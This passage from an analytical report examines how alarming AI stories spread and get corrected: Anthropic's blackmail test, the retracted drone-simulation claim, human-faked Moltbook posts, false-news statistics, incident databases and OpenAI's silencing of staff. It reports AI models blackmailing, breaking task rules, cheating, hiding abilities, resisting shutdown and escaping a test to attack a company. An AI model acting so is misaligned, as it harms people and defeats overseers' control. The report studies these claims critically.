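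The incidents also support the more specific idea that having no acceptable way to reach a goal can push models towards breaking rules. In the blackmail test, researchers had closed every acceptable route to the model's goal. In some of AISI's runs, the faulty prompt accidentally had a similar effect, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly, so in that respect the real behaviour went further than the invented scenario.

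AISI's findings give almost no support to the popular reading of the blackmail story, that AI models will fight to stay switched on. Nobody had threatened to replace AISI's agents, and AISI concludes that they acted to complete the task they had been given. Schneier calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. An agent with no interest in its own survival would have been about as likely to do the same things.

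The incidents do not show that 84% or 96% was a good estimate of anything outside the test, either. They involved different models and different conduct, with the usual filters off, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Matching old warnings to new events also introduces a selection effect. Researchers have published so many demonstrations, including blackmail, cheating at chess, hiding abilities and resisting shutdown, that some would resemble almost any later incident, and people remember those. A fair test would require listing all the earlier demonstrations and counting how many have since had a real counterpart.

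Anthropic now thinks that the blackmail in the original result came mainly from training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). That would fit the comparison with an actor in a role, though a model that plays a villain while controlling a real email account can still do real damage. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not blackmail anyone in the same evaluation after Anthropic changed its training. The zero is good news about that evaluation, but it is no better an estimate of behaviour elsewhere than the 96% was, especially as Opus 4 rarely blackmailed anyone when it said that it was being tested.

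## The simulated drone story and Moltbook: how claims and corrections spread

The blackmail headlines left out important context, but Anthropic had run the tests. Two other famous stories about dangerous AI had less factual basis. In one, a military drone killed its operator in a simulation, but the US Air Force said no such simulation took place. In the other, AI agents plotted against people on Moltbook, their own social network, but humans had written or prompted some of the best-known posts.

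### The drone that killed its operator

On 23 and 24 May 2023, the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference on air combat in London, with about 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates. One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, summarized his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* under the heading "Is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films (Fear of Landing, *Be Nice to Your Drone*).

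In that summary, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving final permission. Because training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, it treated the human's refusals as an obstacle and "then attacked the operator in the simulation". Willison quoted the passage on his blog late on 1 June. Jalopnik admitted in *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* that it was among the outlets that picked up the story.

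The correction came on 2 June, about a day after Willison's post and nine or ten days after the talk. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the society's update, in which he says, "We've never run that experiment". The Air Force instead implied that others were at fault, saying that the remarks "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", according to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim*.

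Hamilton and the Air Force both had reason to deny an embarrassing test, so their denials alone don't prove that it never happened. But his remarks were the story's only source, and none of these reports cites anyone who saw the test. Once he withdrew the claim, no evidence for it remained. He still called the outcome plausible, which should be weighed as an expert's opinion. Even a real simulation would have shown only what a drone did under rules that its designers had chosen.

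The society and Willison added the correction to their original pages, where later readers would see it. Copies elsewhere are harder to fix, and DP Tribune kept a version of the story under the original headline. There seem to be no published figures for how many people saw the claim or the correction. The nearest evidence concerns election rumours on X. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found far more posts about false or misleading stories than posts linking to the relevant fact-checks, even for stories that fact-checkers had covered. Corrections work better when they appear on the claim itself. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* reports sizable drops in engagement after X attached users' notes to misleading posts.

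### What was real on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread quickly on other sites, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. The first anti-human post that Li found dates from 30 January. The message "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans" appeared in 118 identical posts.

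Corrections began within days. On 1 February, an X user showed how he had told his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity", the Daily Dot reported. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist, according to Fortune (2026). Stewart's finding is especially credible because his institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that AI could kill everyone, so it had no obvious reason to debunk such stories. According to Particle's *Moltbook's AI-Only Spectacle Unravels*, MIT Technology Review later found that a human had written a post that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shared.

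The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, as Roytburg (2026) reported on 2 February. Gal Nagli, who worked on the investigation, said his own agent had registered hundreds of thousands of accounts. He also said that anyone with an access key could post as an agent, according to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*

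These findings show that humans could easily fake posts, but not how many they faked. A security researcher quoted in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* called this "close to impossible to measure". Li tried to estimate it from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and a human who steps in disturbs the rhythm. Li's measure is

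coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that waits 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.2. One that waits 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 15.6 hours scores about 1.7, although its average gap is also four hours. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored as autonomous, 54.8% scored as human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

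These labels can mislead. A technical fault can make an agent post irregularly, and an agent that posts regularly may be following its owner's instructions to threaten humanity. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write configuration files that shape what an agent believes and which topics it discusses. Li tests the method mainly on a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach, when agents had to log in again. But Li reports in one passage that the human-run agents returned first, and in another that the autonomous ones did.

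Li also reports that none of six viral themes, such as the religion and the anti-human posts, began with a clearly autonomous account. But the timing method could classify the first author for only four of them. If those four had been picked at random from the classified accounts, there would be a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none were autonomous. The result is therefore weak evidence about who starts viral themes.

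Li's most useful figure is the share of all posts that were anti-human, which was 0.43% before the shutdown and 0.06% afterwards. On a day with 43,000 posts, about the highest rate Li mentions, 0.43% is about 185 posts. That is enough for a week of frightening screenshots, even though more than 99% of posts were about something else. The screenshots would have misled people about the site even if agents had written all the posts in them unprompted.

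The agents did interact with each other. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their assigned personalities. Hostile posts led to more conflict in the replies, but agents usually dropped out of a quarrel rather than escalating it. They rarely held real conversations. In Li's data, an agent that received a comment from another commented in return in only about one case in 100. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity may be a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online.

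Security researchers found exposed passwords and email addresses on Moltbook, as well as widespread malware, according to another Fortune article (2026). These risks were more serious than any plots by the models. Even a hostile post that no human prompted is weak evidence of a plan, because the models learned to write partly from human forums like Reddit.

### How much faster does false news spread?

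Both stories seem to fit a famous finding from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) that false news spreads "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than the truth. The paper covers about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, each consisting of an original post and the chain of retweets that followed it. Six fact-checking organisations had rated the claims.

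True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between the original posters, such as their number of followers. Removing automated accounts did not change the main results. False claims were also more novel, which may be why people shared them, though the researchers couldn't show this.

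Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data by comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) explains that if a true story and a false one have each reached 100 people, the pattern of sharing does not show which is which. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader, so the differences in shape mostly come from the difference in size. Juul and Ugander conclude that false news spreads in much the same way as true news, but people pass it on more readily.

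As with the feedback loop in X's feed, this can make cascades much larger. If each share of a true story leads to 0.5 further shares on average, and each share of a false one leads to 0.85 (70% more), the average cascade contains 2 shares for a true story and 6.7 for a false one.

The shapes are also uncertain because Twitter's data record every retweet as coming from the original poster, so researchers have to guess who saw the post from whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades using different assumptions. For cascades of about 100 people or more, two reconstructions typically shared less than a fifth of their links. The number of people in a cascade does not depend on these guesses, so the finding about size is unaffected.

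Selection effects may still bias the finding about size, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine. Vosoughi and colleagues tested for this by asking three students to judge another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and false claims again spread further. But a rumour-detecting algorithm had found those cascades, so the extra sample probably also left out much ordinary, undisputed news.

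The study also compared individual cascades rather than whole stories. True rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades, so a true story could reach more people in total through many small cascades. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true rumours got more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues discount that study because it was smaller and predates the rise of false news after 2013.

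X's ranking system may add to the advantage of false news. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, simulated the system and found that it helps posts that attract quick likes and reposts but few replies, a pattern more common among posts linking to unreliable websites. They judged posts by the linked website's reputation, not by whether the claim was true.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that, among disputed claims on Twitter in those years, false ones typically produced larger cascades because people shared them more readily. This is a reason to be careful with viral reports, but it does not show what share of them are false. If false reports are three times as likely as true ones to go viral, a quarter of viral reports are false when one in ten of all reports is false, and three quarters are false when half of all reports are.

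### Tracing a report to its source

A reader can learn more about a particular report by tracing its sources than from these averages. She first looks for the earliest statement of the claim and asks who observed the event. Then she checks whether later reports contain independent information and looks for a correction.

Reports should be checked for independence because a copied report adds no evidence. Shared wording is often a sign of copying. Fox News and DP Tribune both described the London conference as bringing together "about 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates", which suggests that one article drew on the other or that both drew on a common source.

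The table applies the method to both stories and to Anthropic's blackmail test.

| Step | Simulated drone | Moltbook plots | Blackmail test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | A talk, known through the society's summary | Posts on the site, though one viral screenshot matched no post | Anthropic's system card |
| Who observed it | Nobody | Anyone could see the posts, but rarely who had prompted them | Anthropic's testers |
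| Independent reports | None found, since the story rested on one man's remarks | Several separate investigations | Few, but the later study came with published code |
| Correction | Full retraction on 2 June 2023 | Piecemeal, from about 1 February 2026 | No retraction, but headlines left out the setting |

Readers should trace corrections to their sources too. Saying that Moltbook was "all fake" would be as wrong as saying that the agents were plotting. Li's 54.8% could easily be misreported as the share of posts written by humans, but the study classified accounts by their timing and did not measure that share.

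### Why famous debunked stories give no error rate

The drone and Moltbook stories don't show that most alarming AI stories are false. People know these two as cautionary tales because they became famous and were then debunked. As with the stories about crooked cardiologists, a writer could easily find ten debunked reports whether 50 or 500 out of 1,000 alarming reports were false.

Investigators spend their time on stories that are both widely shared and suspicious, so many obscure false reports never receive a correction. A list of debunked stories also excludes true reports, just as a list of warnings that later came true excludes false alarms. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. A report of such an attack might have sounded as far-fetched as the drone story in 2023.

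To estimate an error rate, a researcher would have to choose the reports before knowing which were true. They could take all of one month's reports of AI systems attacking or deceiving people, trace each to its source, and count how many were confirmed, refuted or still unresolved. The result would apply only to reports of events, because tracing a forecast of extinction can establish who made it and on what grounds, but not whether it will come true.

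## News coverage of AI risks and the incident databases built from it

To work out what share of alarming reports were true, researchers need to collect the reports, including the forgotten ones. Media researchers have gathered thousands of articles about AI and sorted them by the risks they mention, while the editors of incident databases list the harmful events behind the articles. Their work provides some of the totals needed to calculate that share, which famous stories alone can't provide. But most of it starts from published news, so it usually leaves out whatever journalists missed.

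### How often news about AI mentions extinction

Critics often complain that extinction dominates the coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a June 2023 TIME cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" and describes the media at the time as "flooded with doomsday scenarios."

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched for English-language articles about AI that national news outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described at least one negative effect of AI, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the effects into categories.

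| Risk category | Examples | Share of the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

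An article can count in several rows. Existential risk appeared in about 1,200 articles, or one in 14 of those that reported any harm and under 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers collected.

The 7.2% share for existential risk is approximate. Allaham and colleagues reported only six of their 12 categories, the ones where GPT-4o found at least 70% of the examples that human annotators had marked. In some of the six, more than a third of the model's labels disagreed with the annotators'. With errors of that size, the true share for existential risk could be between about 4.5% and 10%, still far below the share for societal risks.

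A bigger concern is that the researchers could retrieve only 26% of the articles on their final list, mainly because of paywalls, sign-up walls and dead links. A study using this method would probably have missed the *Wall Street Journal*'s exclusive on Coxon.

An average over 34 months can also hide a short burst. If existential risk appeared in 30% of articles for three months and in 5% for the other 31, the average would be 7.2%, assuming equal numbers of articles each month. People who remember many doomsday stories in mid-2023 may therefore be right about those months. They may also be remembering magazine covers, which count the same in this study as articles on inside pages.

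Political leaning made a modest difference. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones, while environmental risk appeared in 0.7% and 2.4%, respectively.

The same team used a different set of categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which sorts 12,385 news articles from six countries into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms received the most coverage in the United States, with 37.3% of articles, and misuse by malicious actors received the most in Australia, with 38.6%. Overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency received the least coverage, at 9.3% across all six countries.

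Extinction has no category of its own there. It falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers chatbots with guardrails that users can easily break. That category appeared in 20.0% of American articles, a figure that could be misquoted as the share of news about AI wiping out humanity. The same researchers' narrower category gives 7%. Within the broader category, right-leaning American outlets tended to write about annihilation and loss of control, and left-leaning ones about what ChatGPT gets wrong.

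The outlets also differed on misuse, which appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36.2% from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets worried about governments making AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets worried about AI spreading far-right propaganda. Both studies used the same news index, period and language model, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

Publications from 2026 mostly suggest that extinction is a minor theme in AI news, though few of them measure it directly. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), an analysis of three major American newspapers, finds more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted financial news into 18 topics and kept the 14 most connected with AI risk. None of the 14 matched the MIT category that includes extinction, though a method that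 looks for recurring themes could miss scattered articles on the subject. Environmental coverage also seems to have stayed rare. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that about 0.05% of all news stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned both AI and climate change.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to state the moral of 8,924 news articles about AI from the United States, Canada, China, India and the Middle East. Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in the North American articles than elsewhere, but the gap shrank to five points once the researchers accounted for how negative each article was. In North American papers, 33% of the articles about AI were negative, versus 41% of a comparison set of articles that weren't mainly about AI. Some of the region's apparent alarm about AI therefore probably reflects how negative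 its news coverage is in general.

Piper and Pearman's articles end in September 2024, and none of these measurements covers the weeks after Coxon resigned. The claim that extinction dominates AI news is wrong for 2022 to 2024, but nobody seems to have tested it for the autumn of 2026.

### Do extinction stories reduce concern about other harms?

Critics also fear that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

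*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

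Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the average ratings.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
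| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (unclear) | +0.07 (unclear) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that chance could easily explain the result after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

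Only the drop of 0.42 points in the May experiment supports the critics. Its p-value after the correction was 0.051, just above the threshold, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. In the February experiment, reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results section, which reports mixed effects and no consistent evidence of distraction.

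Each participant read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such headlines. Participants could also raise all their ratings at once, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The critics are partly concerned about competition for that space and time, which these experiments did not test.

The small rise in the first row shows that a one-sided selection of headlines can make AI seem more dangerous even when nothing new has happened in the world. Participants in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

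Some campaigners instead object that talk of extinction doesn't move people enough. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence public opinion on AI, so they know the problem well but have a stake in which messages campaigns choose.

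### How two databases turn news into counts

AI incident databases list events instead of articles. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Anyone can submit a report of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and human editors decide whether to include it. The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), explains that all reports on one event share a single number. This keeps a widely covered accident from being counted more than once, but accidents that nobody wrote about will probably still be missing.

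*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had 1,460 incidents by the spring of 2026. Just 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions, and most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come across. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the submissions are almost all in English and cover a very small fraction of the incidents in the media.

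With so few contributors, the count can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute a dip in 2022 to limited data collection, not fewer incidents. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. Unless volunteers have since added the missing 2022 incidents, that growth starts from an artificially low year.

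The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, automates the work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI led to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, about ten times as many entries as in the volunteers' database.

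Neither total measures how dangerous AI is. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × harms per use × share of harms that get recorded

If any of the three doubles, so does the count. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Mengesha and colleagues looked separately at incident reports, chatbot failures and total use for American chatbot conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. Removing duplicates and general trend stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Using company figures and surveys, the researchers also estimated that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it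 had risen from 2.4 million to 4 million. But the total number of conversations seeking this support had risen from 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which the chatbot failed in these ways fell from 60% to 33%.

On these figures, entries rose almost tenfold and total harm rose by about two thirds, while harm per conversation fell. The estimate assumes that other chatbots respond much as ChatGPT does. Under the researchers' own error model, there is only a 59% probability that use grew without an increase in harm per conversation.

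The share of harms that get recorded also varies by type. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps before a harm enters a database: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it, and the database must pick up the report and find it within scope. If a shocking chatbot reply has a 90% chance of passing each step, 53% of such replies end up in the database. If unfair credit scoring in a remote region has a 50% chance at each step, fewer than 2% of cases do. The databases therefore under-represent slow and scattered harms.

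Journalists also use the databases as sources. The editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) wrote that deepfake scams are prominent in the news and therefore in the entries they receive. They had earlier described such fraud as a default business model, and a *Guardian* article drew on that analysis in February 2026, so the article and the database are not independent sources.

### A resignation in a list of hazards

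The OECD monitor also lists Coxon's warning as an "AI Hazard", in an entry titled *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks*. The explanation for the label, which a language model wrote, is that no harm has occurred but that his fears indicate a plausible risk of future harm. That is accurate, but his resignation now counts toward a total that also includes injuries and disrupted infrastructure.

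Users can filter out hazards, which made up 37% of entries when Mengesha and colleagues counted, but the hazard category still groups Coxon's warning with physical near-accidents. These are different kinds of evidence, because a near-accident shows something a system did, while a resignation shows what an employee believes about systems that already existed before he left. Anyone who has already taken his thread into account learns nothing more from the higher count of hazards.

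### Estimating how many incidents neither list caught

Comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many in a second catch have the mark.

Suppose one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 24 appear in both. The first database caught 24 of the 40 incidents on the second list, or 60%. If it caught 60% of all incidents too, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. In general,

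estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) / entries on both

which here is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different incidents, so 24 are on neither. With lists this short, chance alone leaves a margin of nearly 20 either way on the total.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. This assumption fails when both lists are drawn from the same newspapers. Suppose that 200 incidents happened but the newspapers covered only 100. If one database contains 60 of those 100 and the other contains 40, with 24 in common, the estimate is again 100, which includes only the incidents the newspapers covered and misses the other 100.

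Fame lowers the estimate further, because both databases are more likely to include famous incidents. If newspapers covered all of 100 incidents, 50 famous and 50 obscure, a database that included 90% of the famous ones and 30% of the obscure ones would contain 60. A second database that included 70% and 10% would contain 40. The two would share about 33 incidents instead of 24, and the estimate would drop to 73.

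Other problems push the estimate up. Lists that specialise in different countries or languages share too few incidents. Researchers may also fail to recognise that two entries describe the same event, which is a real risk with the OECD monitor because it can split one long-running story into several entries.

Mengesha and colleagues think the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database probably draw on many of the same sources, and they use the databases only as a lower limit on harm. Pairing the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, a separate collection of AI incidents and controversies, would have similar problems. In May 2024, the AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The capture-recapture formula would give a total of about 1,190 if they shared 500 incidents and about 1,980 if they shared 300.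 Both accept submissions from anyone, so the same people may well have reported the same articles to both.

A better second list would come from people who don't depend on the press. In the example with 200 incidents, suppose a regulator receives reports of 30 incidents directly from companies, whether or not newspapers covered them. The first database contains 60 of the 200 incidents, or 30%, so we would expect it to contain nine of the regulator's 30. The formula then gives the correct total, 60 × 30 / 9 = 200, though an estimate based on only nine matches has a wide margin of error.

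Some laws could produce such a list, but they are narrow. The EU's AI Act provides for serious-incident reports from companies that supply or use high-risk systems and from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law and, from 2027, New York's apply to only a handful of leading developers. They cover the events most relevant to catastrophe claims, which are catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, but they don't require public disclosure either.

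Financial filings are a poor substitute for news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what companies had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but it matched them by type of risk, not event by event. It also had to leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The OECD's plan to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor would help more, because some of those cases never make the news.

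Mandatory reports wouldn't be fully independent of the press, since a company may report an incident more readily once a journalist has found it. That would again make the estimate too low, and late reports would make incidents seem rarer in recent months than they were. Still, a regulator could keep every report confidential and publish only how many it received and how many of those incidents were already in a public database. The formula requires only those two numbers and the total number of incidents in the database.

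## What AI companies disclosed late or discouraged staff from saying

When an AI system misbehaves inside a company, the public usually finds out because the company discloses it, an employee talks, or an outsider finds traces of it. Since 2024, journalists have documented practices, mostly at OpenAI, that suppress company disclosures and employee accounts.

The documented cases are a selected sample too. When a company succeeds in suppressing information, outsiders have nothing to report, so the known cases are those where suppression failed at some point. Reporters also watch OpenAI more closely than most of its rivals, so a long list of cases there doesn't show that other companies are more open.

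### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the departing researchers who later warned the public, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

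OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day. He said that the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He also took responsibility and said he was embarrassed, in the full reply reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox later reported that he had signed documents that gave the company similar powers over equity, so he had at least had the chance to know.

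His first point, the lack of enforcement, matters less than it seems to. One would expect no enforcement whether nobody noticed the clause or it kept everyone quiet, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the company was releasing "a majority" of them from the ban on criticism. Outsiders could not easily learn who remained bound, because anyone still under the original terms could not say so.

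Such terms make an insider's silence weaker evidence that there is no danger. In the earlier example, each of 20 insiders warns with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The silence of one picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which is moderately reassuring. If two in three of those who would otherwise warn stay silent out of fear, the ratio rises to 0.8/0.93, or about 0.86, and a reader can learn very little from the silence.

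### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. One of the two from DeepMind had also worked at Anthropic (Dataconomy, 2024). Three prominent computer scientists, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

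The signatories listed risks up to human extinction, but their main complaint was that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and limits that outsiders do not, and have little obligation to share it. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from sharing it themselves. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help either, because it protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal.

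The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. It also asked them to protect employees who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. This last request is the most contentious, because companies have legitimate secrets and an employee may misjudge which ones are relevant to safety.

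An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company had just formed a Safety and Security Committee, though VentureBeat noted that many of its members were already on OpenAI's board. Neither the reply nor the committee addressed the request to protect people who go public.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, which fits their claim that employees were afraid to speak. The letter is good evidence that something was holding information back, but it described no particular hidden danger, so it is weak evidence of what that information was.

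Fear of dismissal can keep staff quiet, just as a contract can. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation. Neither outsiders nor her former colleagues can tell who is right, and those colleagues have to decide whether to raise concerns of their own.

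### The dispute over economic research

A company can also suppress bad news by not publishing its own research. In late 2025, four anonymous sources told the magazine Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures, according to the Wired report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left was the economist Tom Cunningham. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

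OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that the company also pointed to its new chief economist. It adds that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had urged the company to take responsibility for outcomes as a leader in the field. OpenAI's answer is compatible with the staffer's allegation, since a team with a wider scope can still hold back its least welcome results.

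Settling the matter would require a list of the studies the team began, what each found, and whether OpenAI published it. Medicine has a partial version of such a list, because researchers must register many clinical trials before they start. OpenAI now brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects. That would help most if they could publish without the company's approval.

Lost jobs are not a catastrophe in the sense used here. But the same company also decides whether to publish findings about more extreme risks, and it has at least as much to lose from publishing them.

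### The incidents of 2026

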